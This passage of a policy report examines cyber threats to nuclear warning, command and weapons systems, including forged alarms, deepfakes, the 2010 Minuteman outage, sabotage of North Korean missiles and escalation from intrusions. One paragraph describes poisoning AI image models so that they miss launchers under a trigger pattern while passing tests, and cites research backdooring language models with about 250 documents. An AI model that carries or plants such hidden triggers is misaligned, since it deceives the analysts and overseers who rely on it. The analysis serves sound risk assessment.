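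If an intruder had a 1-in-100,000 chance of faking alarms from both sensors on each occasion, the 10 million occasions would produce about 100 forged double alarms, along with one from a real attack and one from coincidence. The probability that a double alarm meant a real attack would then be only about 1%.

A crisis changes the starting point. Suppose the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000:

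| Starting chance of attack | What the sensors report | Chance the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Satellite alarm, radar not yet in range | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | Both alarms, no intruder possible | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | Both alarms, joint fake 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Satellite alarm, radar not yet in range | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Both alarms, no intruder possible | over 99.9% |
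| 1 in 1,000 | Both alarms, joint fake 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

The general formula for two alarms is

P = p·d² / [p·d² + (1 − p)(f₁·f₂ + c)]

where p is the starting chance of an attack, d is the detection rate, f₁ and f₂ are the two false-alarm rates, and c is the chance of a joint fake. In this example f₁·f₂ is 1 in 10 million. Once c is much larger than that, improving the sensors hardly matters. Making both of them ten times less prone to false alarms would leave the 1% in the table almost unchanged. When c dominates in this way, the answer depends on whether a real attack is more likely than a joint fake, and at equal odds it is about 50%.

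That rule is hard to apply in a crisis, because tension makes a real attack more likely and also gives a third party more reason to fake one.

The same arithmetic applies when hacking could hide a real attack. A president who has heard that radars can be hacked has less reason to be reassured when one detects nothing. Suppose that in the crisis the satellite raises an alarm and the radar, by now in range, shows nothing. If the radar is trustworthy, this result cuts the chance of a real attack from 91% to about 9%. If there is a 10% chance that a real attacker would also have blinded the radar, the chance of a real attack falls only to about 52%.

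None of these inputs is known, least of all p and c, but the false-alarm rates can be compared with old records. If the satellite made one judgement a minute, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a false alarm about once a week. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or roughly one every five days, so the invented rate is not absurd for that period. But a 1 in 10 million chance of attack each minute would mean a real attack about every 19 years. That is too often, so the peacetime figures in the table are probably too high as well.

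The records show 147 such conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, of which four went on to the next stage and none reached the stage that brings in the president. Two of the four began with real objects, a decaying rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two came from the test data and the faulty chip. The crews' filtering worked, but it gave them practice only with accidents, whereas an attacker could adapt to their checks.

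### The argument from intrusion to launch

Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, warn that an attacker could enter a nuclear weapons system without the state's knowledge. SiliconANGLE (2018) quotes their conclusion that launches could stem from "an unwitting reliance on false information and data". For this to happen, four things have to be true:

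1. Access: an intruder can alter the data that warning crews or leaders see.
2. Consistency: the false data agrees across sensors and command posts for long enough to matter.
3. Belief: the crews and the leader take it for a real attack.
4. Action: the leader orders a launch before anything has landed.

The evidence on whether attackers could gain access to these systems is mixed. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that someone could tamper with infrared sensors in the supply chain or insert false alerts into the computers that relay warnings. Herbert Lin, who served on NTI's study group and later wrote *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), expected nuclear weapons systems to remain vulnerable whatever improvements governments made, and concluded that nuclear posture would have to change to compensate. Lindsay agrees that the vulnerabilities exist but thinks people underestimate how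 hard they are to exploit. He argues that an attacker would need the kind of detailed knowledge that Stuxnet required, as well as rehearsals and a good idea of how the people in the system would react. He doubts that non-state groups could do much. Unal (2018) likewise writes in *Cyber Armageddon* that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require extraordinary state-level capabilities.

Together, these judgements make the scenario less plausible, because a faked attack appeals most to third parties, and most third parties lack the means to carry one out. The exceptions would be another nuclear power that wanted two rivals to fight, or a group that had acquired state-level skills. Better AI hacking tools might make such groups more common. Lindsay adds that the attacker would need a reason to expect to benefit from starting a nuclear war.

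Making false warning data consistent is harder than gaining access to the systems, at least against the United States. An attacker faking a missile launch has to produce heat signals in the satellite data and then, several minutes later, radar tracks that match them in number, speed and direction. The attacker could corrupt each sensor's data separately, which multiplies the work, or corrupt the data where the streams are combined. Accidents had the second effect in 1979 and 1980, and both times the raw sensor data contradicted the displays.

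In the 1980 network that Hart and Goldwater describe, the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four main command posts, so a false display at NORAD could not mislead the others for long. But the remaining radars, including those that would detect land-based missiles from the Soviet Union, sent data only to NORAD, and the other posts had to accept NORAD's version. Until that June, Strategic Air Command's duty officer also had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare the direct data with NORAD's. How the equivalent links are arranged today is secret. A later Chatham House paper on NATO describes some redundancy between American satellites and ground radars, and notes that all parts of the system contain digital components.

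A forger may not need a complete fake, however, if the president decides before the radars could have detected anything.

Past false alarms suggest that decision-makers would doubt a false warning of attack. Lindsay notes that there have been hundreds, if not thousands, of false alarms without a decision to launch, and he asks whether this reflects luck or well-run organisations. This record is reassuring about accidents but less informative about deception, because crews rejected the accidental alarms for reasons a forger would try to remove: other sensors detected nothing, the numbers were inconsistent, the apparent attack was implausibly small, or the political situation was calm. A forger can also choose when to act and cut communications between the two governments. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe a scenario in which Russian commanders doubt a warning of incoming American missiles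 but cannot reach anyone in the United States to ask.

Leaders who know about hacking should be harder to fool, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer worry that even a president and aides who know a warning could be fake, as in another of their scenarios, would have no time to find out. People who have learned to distrust their screens may also distrust a true warning. Hart and Goldwater raised a version of this problem in 1980, when they asked whether the crews, who had handled the stray data well, could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An attacker might therefore want to send an obviously fake warning before a real attack.

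The premise that gets the least attention is that a leader who believes a false warning would fire at once instead of waiting for more evidence. Lindsay considers the usual account incomplete unless it explains why. The standard explanation, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer share, is that the leader would fear losing the land-based missiles. Lindsay answers that firing because one's position is getting worse is not strictly rational, since more retaliation would follow and negotiating should look more attractive. He grants that frightened or exhausted people may do it anyway.

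The strength of this premise depends on the country. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, normally at several days' notice to fire, so a false warning lasting a few minutes could hardly produce a British launch. Chatham House points out that the word "normally" allows for shorter notice in a crisis. American submarines also give a president the option of waiting. A country whose few weapons sit at known bases has much more reason to fire early.

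If each of the four premises had a one-in-ten chance of holding, given the ones before it, one attempt in 10,000 would lead to a launch. These figures are also invented. But a crisis would make decision-makers more likely both to believe false information and to act on it. If each of those chances rose to one in two, one attempt in 400 would lead to a launch. The argument is therefore stronger for a crisis between two nuclear powers than for a surprise in peacetime.

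NTI's report says false warnings could "absolutely" appear during a crisis, citing the 1980 false alarm caused by a faulty chip and the 1983 one caused by sunlight. These cases are evidence that false indications arise and reach the people on duty, but not that anyone could deliberately fake consistent signs of an attack. The public evidence better fits Lindsay's conclusion that all such scenarios are very unlikely but matter because a nuclear war would be so destructive.

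A forged warning could do harm even without causing a launch. In response to false alarms, American fighters took off in 1979 and bomber crews started their engines in 1980. The other side may be able to see such precautions. When journalists asked the Pentagon at the time whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, an unnamed official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". A deception meant only to set off such alerts would just have to make duty officers follow their checklist, as crews have already done in response to accidents.

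### Lies that bypass the warning system

In the worked example, raising the starting chance of an attack from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 raised the probability that a single satellite alarm meant a real attack from 0.1% to 91%. Someone who persuades a leader that war is near can therefore make a false alarm much more believable without breaking into a warning network. Lindsay includes this among his 21 pathways, as confusion from media and intelligence reports that makes every other error more likely.

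In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The minister named in the story had left office months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry publicly answered that the report was fictitious.

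Asif, a member of Pakistan's top nuclear body, believed a crude fake that a phone call or a search would have exposed, and he responded by tweeting a reminder that Pakistan has nuclear weapons. The tweet was not an order, and he could not have ordered a nuclear strike on his own. Nobody hacked anything, and there is no public sign that either country moved any forces. Of the four premises, the case supports the one about belief but provides very little evidence about action.

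Deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images of real people made with AI, could make such stories more convincing. In March 2022, hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. In June 2023, radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin that announced an invasion and martial law. Neither deception had much effect. The Zelensky video was clumsy, and he responded with a real one. The Kremlin quickly called the Putin broadcast a hack.

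The failures are partly reassuring. A head of government has sources on the state of the war besides television, and the person in the fake can usually deny it. But a denial takes time and has to reach its audience. A fake recording of a rival's leader ordering a strike would be harder to deal with if an intelligence service received it as a secret intercept than if it were broadcast publicly, because the service could not ask the leader about it without revealing what it had. There is no public case of this, and forged intercepts predate AI, which mainly makes them easier to produce.

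On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the islands. Route Fifty's *Hawaii and the Horror of Human Error* (2018) reports that the alert took 38 minutes to correct, longer than a missile from Russia would need to reach the American mainland. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Hawaii's False Missile Alert* summarises the state's findings that it was too easy for one person to send the message and that the system was not designed to cancel an alert quickly.

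The alert went from a state agency to the public, and the armed forces' own sensors showed nothing, so this was not a close call. A hacker who sent the same message would cause panic but would not change NORAD's sensor data. During a confrontation, the message might still do damage indirectly if a rival saw people taking shelter and concluded that their government was expecting or planning a war, though whether a rival would conclude this is speculation.

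AI gives adversaries another way to mislead leaders, through the software that sorts intelligence before any analyst reads it. An adversary can manipulate the software's inputs, for example by altering an image file or painting a decoy so that the software identifies it as a missile launcher. An adversary can also poison the data by planting false examples in the material used to train a model. A model trained on poisoned pictures might overlook launchers under a particular pattern of netting, yet count launchers correctly in every test because the test pictures would not contain that pattern. If real launchers then moved out under that netting, the software would report nothing unusual, and preparations for an attack would stay hidden. Poisoning could also make routine exercises look like mobilisation, so that everyone would already think an attack more likely when the next alarm came.

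Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that only about 250 planted documents were enough to poison language models of several sizes, making them produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. An analyst would notice gibberish at once. Teaching a model to give a plausible wrong answer about one country's missiles, while answering other questions normally, is harder, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done it to a military system.

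Intelligence services can protect their training data by collecting it themselves and keeping it secret, but a model that began as a commercial product will already have been trained on data from the open internet. Secrecy is less effective against manipulated inputs, because an adversary can choose what to place in a satellite's view.

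## Interference with weapons and launch orders

An attacker who cannot deceive a leader could still target the weapons or the launch orders sent to their crews. A cyber operation might disable a weapon, so that a missile stays in its silo or flies off course. It might stop a valid launch order from reaching a working weapon. Or it might cause an unauthorised launch, in which a weapon fires without an order from anyone entitled to give one.

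### Why it is harder to cause a launch than to prevent one

A missile needs power, a communication link, a guidance computer, the right codes and a working engine. Disrupting any one of these can stop it, but an intruder who wants to launch the missile needs all of them to work and must also get past safeguards against unauthorized launch.

For American land-based missiles, those safeguards include many separate codes for arming, targeting and launching, according to *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (Borja, 2020). The crews do not have all of these codes. The president's code reportedly exists only in physical form, so an intruder could not copy it from a computer. Two crews must also vote to launch, and a second control centre monitors the first one's commands. Borja discusses several kinds of weakness in the missile force and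 concludes that they would not let an attacker retarget and launch a missile.

The difference could be large, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an unauthorised launch requires defeating four safeguards, and an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each one, independently. The chance of defeating all four is 1 in 10,000. If the missile also has four essential parts, and the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each one, again independently, the chance of breaking at least one is about 34%.

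This comparison exaggerates the difference for two reasons. First, one insider or one flaw in shared equipment might defeat several safeguards, so they are not fully independent. If the attacker had a 1% chance of recruiting someone who could bypass all four, the chance of an unauthorised launch would rise from 0.01% to about 1%. Second, the 34% applies to a single missile, and the United States has about 400 on land. Disabling one achieves very little, so an attacker would need a flaw they all share.

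Blocking a launch order can also be hard, because governments build several routes for it, much as they use multiple codes to protect against an unauthorised launch. American launch orders can travel by telephone, satellite and radio. According to Chatham House, France has a last-resort system, with antennas carried by balloons and vehicles, in case its main network fails. If an attacker had a 10% chance of blocking each of three independent routes, the chance of blocking all three would be 1 in 1,000.

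Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, was less confident about the safeguards. In Gulf News' *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, he wrote that the missiles would fire as soon as they received a short stream of computer code, whoever sent it. That is good reason to worry about how well the codes are protected, but an attacker would still have to obtain them.

Blair also reports that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon found a flaw that could have let outsiders take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine, which sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then required crews to get confirmation from a second source before accepting an unexpected launch order. Blair learned of this from interviews with military officials, and he does not report that anyone exploited the flaw. The new rule makes a forged order less likely to succeed, but an enemy might be able to stop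 a real one by blocking only the confirmation.

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a launch order sent through a compromised command system possible but "perhaps less credible" than a cyberattack that helps thieves reach a weapon. A forged order would attract attention immediately because crews would have to act on it. For the attack to succeed, every safeguard would have to fail before anyone called to verify the order.

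### Fifty missiles out of contact

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, an officer at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming reported that 50 Minuteman missiles had lost contact with their control centres. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on transcripts of that night's phone calls, describes crews who did not know what was wrong or how to fix it.

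The cause was a loose circuit card. A maintenance worker had installed it at one control centre about ten hours earlier, and it had slipped a sixteenth of an inch out of place. The centre shared a communication channel with four others, and the five took turns transmitting. When the centre with the loose card began to transmit out of turn, it jammed the channel for all five. For about 45 minutes, the crews could see only that the missiles were "down".

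The Air Force could still have launched the missiles by radio from an aircraft, but the ground crews could not launch them or monitor their condition. *The Atlantic* also reported, in an early account quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), that the alarms for intruders and warhead removal were offline.

The outage also removed a safeguard. Borja explains that the ground centres normally transmit a continuous signal that stops the missiles from obeying commands from the air. Without it, the crews could not have stopped a launch command from an aircraft, or from someone imitating one. An Air Force spokesman said there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is probably right, because an impostor would still have needed the correct command and codes.

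The symptoms did not rule out an attack, so commanders had to consider one. VICE News lists a renegade crew, someone splicing into the underground cables, and hackers using the missiles' radio receivers as possible causes that night. Cameras showed that the missiles were still in their silos, but *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that physically inspecting all the sites took several hours. In a real crisis, a president might have had to decide what to do long before the inspectors finished.

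The fault was also avoidable. Loose cards had caused similar trouble in 1998, and the Air Force had not carried out all the recommendations from the investigation that followed. In 2011 it spent more than $10 million on new software, hardware to hold the cards in place, and equipment to detect this kind of jamming.

People disagreed about how much the outage mattered. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer*, a former launch officer calls it a serious reliability problem that one small circuit board could make the country lose control of 50 missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* argues that the outage would have affected deterrence only in the very unlikely case that Russia was considering an attack at that moment, knew about the failure, and was willing to face 1,500 American warheads but not 1,550.

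This argument is convincing for an accident but weaker for sabotage, since a saboteur would know about the failure and could choose when it happened. To gain much from such an outage, though, an attacker would still have to repeat it across the other squadrons and deal with the submarines. The 2010 fault shows that one bad component could cut contact with a whole squadron, but not that an outsider could have caused the same failure.

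### Faults that stay hidden

The crews in Wyoming noticed the problem at once. Sabotage that left the status displays normal would go unrepaired.

After the outage, President Obama ordered a review, known as Red Domino, of whether hackers could interfere with the missiles. Blair writes that the investigators found a flaw that could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote the review, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". The review is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two men disagree about what it found or about how serious the findings were.

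Testing should catch some hidden faults. The Air Force fires missiles from a test range in California, tests the software in the control centres, and runs simulated launches in the silos, stopping just before ignition. These checks are good at finding worn parts and programming errors that appear under ordinary conditions. Malicious code could in principle stay inactive during a simulated launch and act only in a real one, although its author would need to know how the two differ. There is no public evidence that anyone has placed such code in a nuclear missile.

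A blocked order might also go unnoticed until it was too late. In 2015 tests of new satellite communication terminals, some nuclear emergency messages did not arrive and others arrived corrupted, Borja reports. Hardware and software faults caused this, and the testers noticed the problem because they knew what they had sent. In wartime a crew would not know that a message was missing. The sender might not know either, especially if the message was for a submerged submarine, which usually avoids transmitting to keep its position hidden. Regular test messages reduce this risk but cannot rule out interference that begins only when the real order is sent.

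### Attacking missiles before launch

"Left of launch" means stopping a missile before it is fired, by cyber or other means. The name comes from a timeline on which everything before launch is to its left. American officials have also used the term for attacks in the first seconds of flight.

Much of the public information about the American programme comes from a *New York Times* investigation, which also appeared as Anchorage Daily News' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017). It reports that President George W. Bush expanded efforts to plant defective parts in North Korea's missile supply chain. In 2013 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff publicly described a plan to use cyberwarfare, directed energy (such as lasers) and electronic attack (such as jamming) against missiles. Obama ordered more cyber and electronic strikes in early 2014, partly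 because the interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles had failed in 56% of their flight tests.

Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) reports that the United States also carried out cyberattacks on Iranian weapons systems after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. The attacks were meant to prevent missile launches against American targets in the region. Because Iran has no nuclear weapons, they are evidence of willingness to attack missile systems but not of an ability to disable a nuclear force. The cyber operations in the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites are not evidence of that ability either.

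Sabotaging missile tests is easier than stopping missiles in a war. Sabotage that makes half of an opponent's tests fail delays the opponent's missiles, but in a nuclear war, one missile getting through could destroy a city. If sabotage had an 80% chance of stopping each of ten missiles, independently, the chance of stopping all ten would be only about 11%. A flaw shared by every missile could give a better chance of stopping them all, but if the opponent found and fixed it, all ten would work.

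An attacker who tries a sabotage method on a flight test learns whether it works, but any failure it causes gives the victim's engineers something to investigate. If the attacker saves the method for a war, the victim is less likely to notice it beforehand, but it may never have worked on a real missile.

The World Economic Forum (2019) warns that a government that doubts its missiles will work might fire them in a war before it loses the chance. It also warns that a country that falsely claims it can interfere with an opponent's missiles may have its bluff called.

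### Did sabotage cause North Korea's missile failures?

In 2016 North Korea repeatedly tested the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile based on a Soviet design, and most of the tests failed. The *Times* reported a failure rate of 88% and said that, by most accounts, the American programme had made the failures worse. It also acknowledged that manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence could explain failed launches. The reporters left out details at the request of US officials.

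The 88% figure is based on very few tests. 38 North's *North Korea's Musudan Missile* (2016) refers to eight known flights, so the figure presumably means seven failures out of eight. The number of failures is also uncertain, since Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on North Korean missiles, counted five.

How strongly those failures suggest sabotage depends on how often such a missile would normally fail. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* compares the 88% failure rate with a 13% rate for Russians using the same type of missile. But the Musudan was a modified missile that North Korea had barely tested, so the early record of a new missile is a better comparison. Nine of the first ten launches of the American Redstone failed, though it later became known for its reliability.

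The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose sabotage would raise the failure rate to 90%. The table shows the chance of exactly seven failures in eight flights under different assumptions.

| Assumed failure rate | Chance of exactly seven failures in eight |
|---|---|
| 13%, as for the Russian missiles | About 4 in a million |
| 70%, an invented rate for a new missile in rushed tests | 20% |
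| 90%, an invented rate with sabotage | 38% |

To someone who expects a failure rate of 13%, seven failures are overwhelming evidence that something unusual happened. To someone who expects 70%, the same record is weak evidence of sabotage, because it is only about twice as likely with sabotage as without it.

There are good reasons to expect North Korea's missile tests to fail often. The Lowy Institute's *North Korea's missile tests keep failing* explains that engineers usually stop flying a rocket after a failure while they find the cause, which can take six months or more. North Korea tried again within weeks, and sometimes within hours. 38 North's *Musudan Could Be Operational Sooner Than Expected* (2016) notes that this pace made individual failures more likely but also taught the engineers more. After one launch in October 2016, South Korean authorities blamed defects in the fuel lines,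 according to a news agency report in ROK Drop's *Musudan Launcher Damaged In Failed Missile Test*.

In *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, Lewis (2017) attributes North Korea's failed launches to its development of many new missiles at once. Lewis cites a database in which 51 of the 66 missiles launched since the start of 2014 succeeded, with the failures concentrated in a few new designs. This pattern fits ordinary development problems, but it would also fit sabotage aimed at new missiles, which are the ones the United States most wanted to delay. The success of older missiles therefore does little to rule out sabotage.

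Lewis also argues that hackers who could reach North Korea's missiles should have been able to reach Iran's, since the two countries cooperated closely, but Iranian missiles were not failing in the same way. This is some evidence against a flaw in shared parts or software, though it does not rule out an operation against a North Korean factory or test site.

In *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, Schiller and Hayes (2017) make the more technical objection that hacking a missile's guidance system requires software to change and a way to reach it. If the Musudan kept the guidance system of the 1960s Soviet missile it is based on, it was probably mechanical and had no software. Even a modern guidance computer would be hard to hack, because it would be unlikely to have an internet connection and the US probably knew little about its code.

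Their argument makes it unlikely that hackers steered the missiles off course through their guidance systems, but it does not cover other methods, such as defective parts or interference with ground equipment. The Stimson Center cites a passage in Bob Woodward's book *Fear* about cyberattacks on the command, control, telemetry (data sent back in flight) and guidance systems of North Korean missiles before and during test launches. Woodward described the success rate as mixed. If he is right, the operations took place, but it is unclear how many failures they caused.

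Outsiders would need the malicious code, the wreckage, or the data from the failed flights to settle the question. Researchers had Stuxnet's code and could work out what it did. Here the evidence is in North Korea, at the bottom of the sea, or in classified American files. Each side also has reasons to mislead. Schiller and Hayes suggest that the leak to the *Times* might have been part of a policy dispute in Washington, or an attempt to spread suspicion and provoke purges inside North Korea's missile programme, though they say they do not know.

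The United States probably tried to sabotage North Korea's missile tests, but engineering problems alone could explain the failures. Any delay was limited, since North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles in July and November 2017.

### Submarines at sea

Britain's four nuclear-armed submarines carry Trident missiles, and at least one is always on patrol. Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, said these submarines "operate in isolation" on patrol. In *Hacking UK Trident* (2017), the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a disarmament think tank, argued that this isolation was not enough protection, because malicious code could get aboard before a submarine left port.

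Fallon and BASIC can both be right, since they are talking about different times. The Chatham House paper on NATO says that isolation reduces the opportunities for an attack at sea, but that attackers are more likely to get in during construction or maintenance. The submarines also use a customised version of Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for in 2014, although VICE News reports that the submarines have special safeguards. An attacker would still have to find a route into the submarine, but an outdated operating system makes such a route easier to exploit.

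Hidden code could most plausibly disable something, because it could be triggered by an event on board, such as launch preparations, without a signal from outside. Interfering with satellite navigation would probably not be enough, because the missiles are believed to navigate by motion sensors and star sightings rather than GPS.

It would be easier to block a launch order by attacking the transmitters on land. Submerged British submarines receive very low frequency radio, reportedly sent mainly from Skelton in northern England. NATO transmitters provide other routes, and each captain has a letter from the prime minister as a last resort. An attack on Skelton alone might therefore only delay an order, and staff there would probably notice quickly that the transmitter had failed.

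An unauthorised launch is much harder to imagine. The warheads have no assigned targets in peacetime, and the submarines normally need several days' notice to fire. An attacker would have to provide a target and get past the crew, who would have plenty of time to notice that something was wrong.

Britain's small force makes hidden sabotage more serious. If only one submarine is on patrol, disabling it would leave Britain with no usable nuclear weapons at sea, and sending out another would not help if it had the same flaw. Neither the crew nor the government might find out until the missiles failed. But the attacker could not be sure the sabotage would work, because maintenance crews might have replaced the equipment containing the malicious code, and the code could not easily transmit from a submerged submarine.

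## Intrusions mistaken for the start of an attack

A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear networks may react as if an attack has begun, even if the intruder only meant to gather information. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, treats this as a form of inadvertent escalation, in which operations or threats worsen a conflict without anyone intending them to. This can happen even if the intruder has no working way to sabotage anything, as long as the victim believes that one might exist.

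### Why spying looks like preparation for sabotage

Spying on a network and sabotaging it begin the same way. The intruder finds a flaw, uses it to get in, installs hidden software and maps what is there. A spy then copies information, while a saboteur changes it or shuts something down, perhaps years later. Until that last step, the victim may find the same software in either case, and that software may be able to download new instructions. Lindsay notes that Stuxnet started as a reconnaissance operation.

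Armed forces use the term "operational preparation of the environment" for steps that lay the groundwork for a later attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a US-China crisis might escalate, describes such preparation as hard to distinguish from espionage.

Experts can take the software apart to see what it does, but leaders in a crisis may have to act before the experts finish. Acton points out that even if the experts establish that the software can only copy files, the intruder could use the same flaw to install something more harmful until the victim closes it.

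If a spy and a saboteur would both leave the same software behind, finding it doesn't help leaders tell which one they are facing. They have to rely on what they already believed about the rival's intentions, and in a crisis they probably believe that the rival intends to attack.

The intruder's purpose may even be defensive, since each of two nuclear rivals wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch. According to Acton, no practical group of high-resolution satellites could watch one place continuously, but access to a rival's command network might allow continuous monitoring. Lindsay adds that an intruder might only want to confirm that the rival's deterrent works. He follows Ben Buchanan in calling the resulting problem the cybersecurity dilemma. Buchanan extended Robert Jervis's older idea of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another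 feel less safe.

Other kinds of spying are less likely to cause this alarm. A government can watch missiles from the air without seeming to threaten them by sending an unarmed drone, but hackers have no similar way to show that they are only spying. A country also rarely learns whether it has hidden its missiles from satellites, but if it catches an intruder in its command network, it knows that some of its defences have failed. It might worry even if it were sure the intruder was only spying, because an attacker could use the stolen locations of mobile missiles to destroy them.

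The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Acton quotes Richard Clarke, a White House official, as saying that the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The intruders turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the case is limited evidence of how two nuclear powers would handle such a mistake, but it shows how easily a government in a crisis can suspect the country it is already confronting.

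A state may suspect a cyber-attack when there is no intruder. Acton argues that this suspicion could be rational, even without any sign of an attack, if the state has a high opinion of its rival's hackers. An ordinary breakdown would add to the suspicion, as it did when 50 American missiles lost contact in 2010. Operators who might be blamed for a breakdown also have a motive to attribute it to hackers.

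### Acton's argument about entanglement

Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, networks or bases for nuclear and conventional missions, so that an attack on one is also an attack on the other. American early-warning satellites, for example, would detect a nuclear attack, but, as an article in War on the Rocks explains, they also trigger defences against missiles with conventional warheads. An enemy in a purely conventional war would therefore have good reason to disable them, which would remove part of the American nuclear warning system.

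This concern goes back at least to Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, about the nuclear risks of conventional war. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists the book among the most important works on the subject. Acton applied the idea to modern command systems in 2018 and extended it to cyber operations in 2020.

His argument starts from how much equipment nuclear and conventional forces share. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has delivery systems that can carry either kind of weapon, and the United States has communication and warning systems that serve both kinds of forces. China and Russia may have such systems too, but they disclose less. This sharing is probably growing. Schneider writes that when there were only a few of the most valuable warning sensors, they rarely had a conventional mission as well, while today's processing centres combine data from many sensors for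 both purposes.

Acton argues that an enemy in a conventional war would have strong reasons to attack these shared systems. His paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2018) gives the example of Russian early-warning radars, which also track objects in space. The United States might attack them to protect its satellites from Russian weapons. Malicious software meant for a conventional network might also spread to a nuclear one by accident. This risk is harder to estimate than the chance that a bomb will hit the building next door, because military planners rarely have a complete map of an enemy's networks.

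An attacker who understood the danger might leave shared systems alone, although that would put it at a disadvantage if those systems were helping the enemy to win. Schneider objects that entanglement puts nuclear warning at less risk if a country has many small sensors with many links between them, because no single sensor then matters much to an attacker. But she thinks the large centres that process the data would be tempting targets even in a limited war.

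The victim must also interpret the attack as a move against its nuclear forces, which it could do for different reasons. A country that fears losing its weapons may feel pressure to use them first, which Acton calls "crisis instability". One that expects its weapons to survive may still take an attack on its warning satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike ("misinterpreted warning"). A country might also fear that it will soon be unable to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying the enemy's missiles, and so attack them while it still can (the "damage-limitation window").

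Acton considers China and Russia more prone to crisis instability. He expects misinterpreted warning to matter more in the United States, which is more confident that its forces would survive. He quotes two Chinese scholars, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found that Chinese analysts were acutely aware that hackers might get into their country's nuclear command system. Russian experts publicly disagreed with one another. Three wrote that Russia's system was isolated and in all probability not vulnerable to cyberattack, while another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. These statements are several years old and come from analysts, not the leaders who would have to interpret an intrusion.

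Finally, the victim's response has to make nuclear war more likely. Acton thinks a frightened state would be more likely to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, to scare its opponent into backing down, than to launch everything. It might also take lesser steps that add to the risk later, such as issuing nuclear threats or dispersing mobile missiles. He notes that American policy published in 2018 explicitly raised the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. The article in War on the Rocks argues that this threat would have some logic if those systems had no other function, because only a country preparing a nuclear strike would then attack them. That logic fails under entanglement, because the systems also have non-nuclear functions and a country might attack them for other reasons.

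The claim about how a leader would respond is the weakest part of the argument. As with a false warning of attack, Lindsay objects that a worsening position gives a leader more reason to negotiate than to fire. No nuclear power is publicly known to have faced this situation in a war, so we can only guess whether fear would outweigh that reason.

### Threats that must be seen and exploits that must stay hidden

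An intrusion can also make war more likely if the victim never finds it. In the cyber commitment problem, neither side backs down because one has secretly disabled the other's weapons. Lindsay and the political scientist Erik Gartzke described this problem in 2017, starting from a difference between nuclear and cyber weapons. A nuclear threat works by being shown, and a government can let rivals see its missiles and submarines because seeing them does little to help anyone defend against them. A cyber exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in a system, usually works only while it is hidden.

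Governments sought secret advantages over a rival's nuclear forces long before today's networks existed. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, a US Cold War programme that combined electronic warfare and information operations to disrupt Soviet command of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned about it through espionage and said it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". The programme is evidence that the United States wanted this ability, but not that the methods would have worked.

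A simple bargaining model shows how a hidden advantage can prevent a settlement. Suppose countries A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 to each of them, such as a territory they could divide. A thinks its chance of winning a war is p_A and that fighting would cost it c_A. War is then worth p_A − c_A to A, which will not accept a smaller share in a settlement. B similarly wants at least p_B − c_B. Both can be satisfied only if these two minimum shares add up to no more than 1, which means that

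p_A + p_B ≤ 1 + c_A + c_B

In other words, the two estimates of winning must sum to no more than 1 plus the total cost of war.

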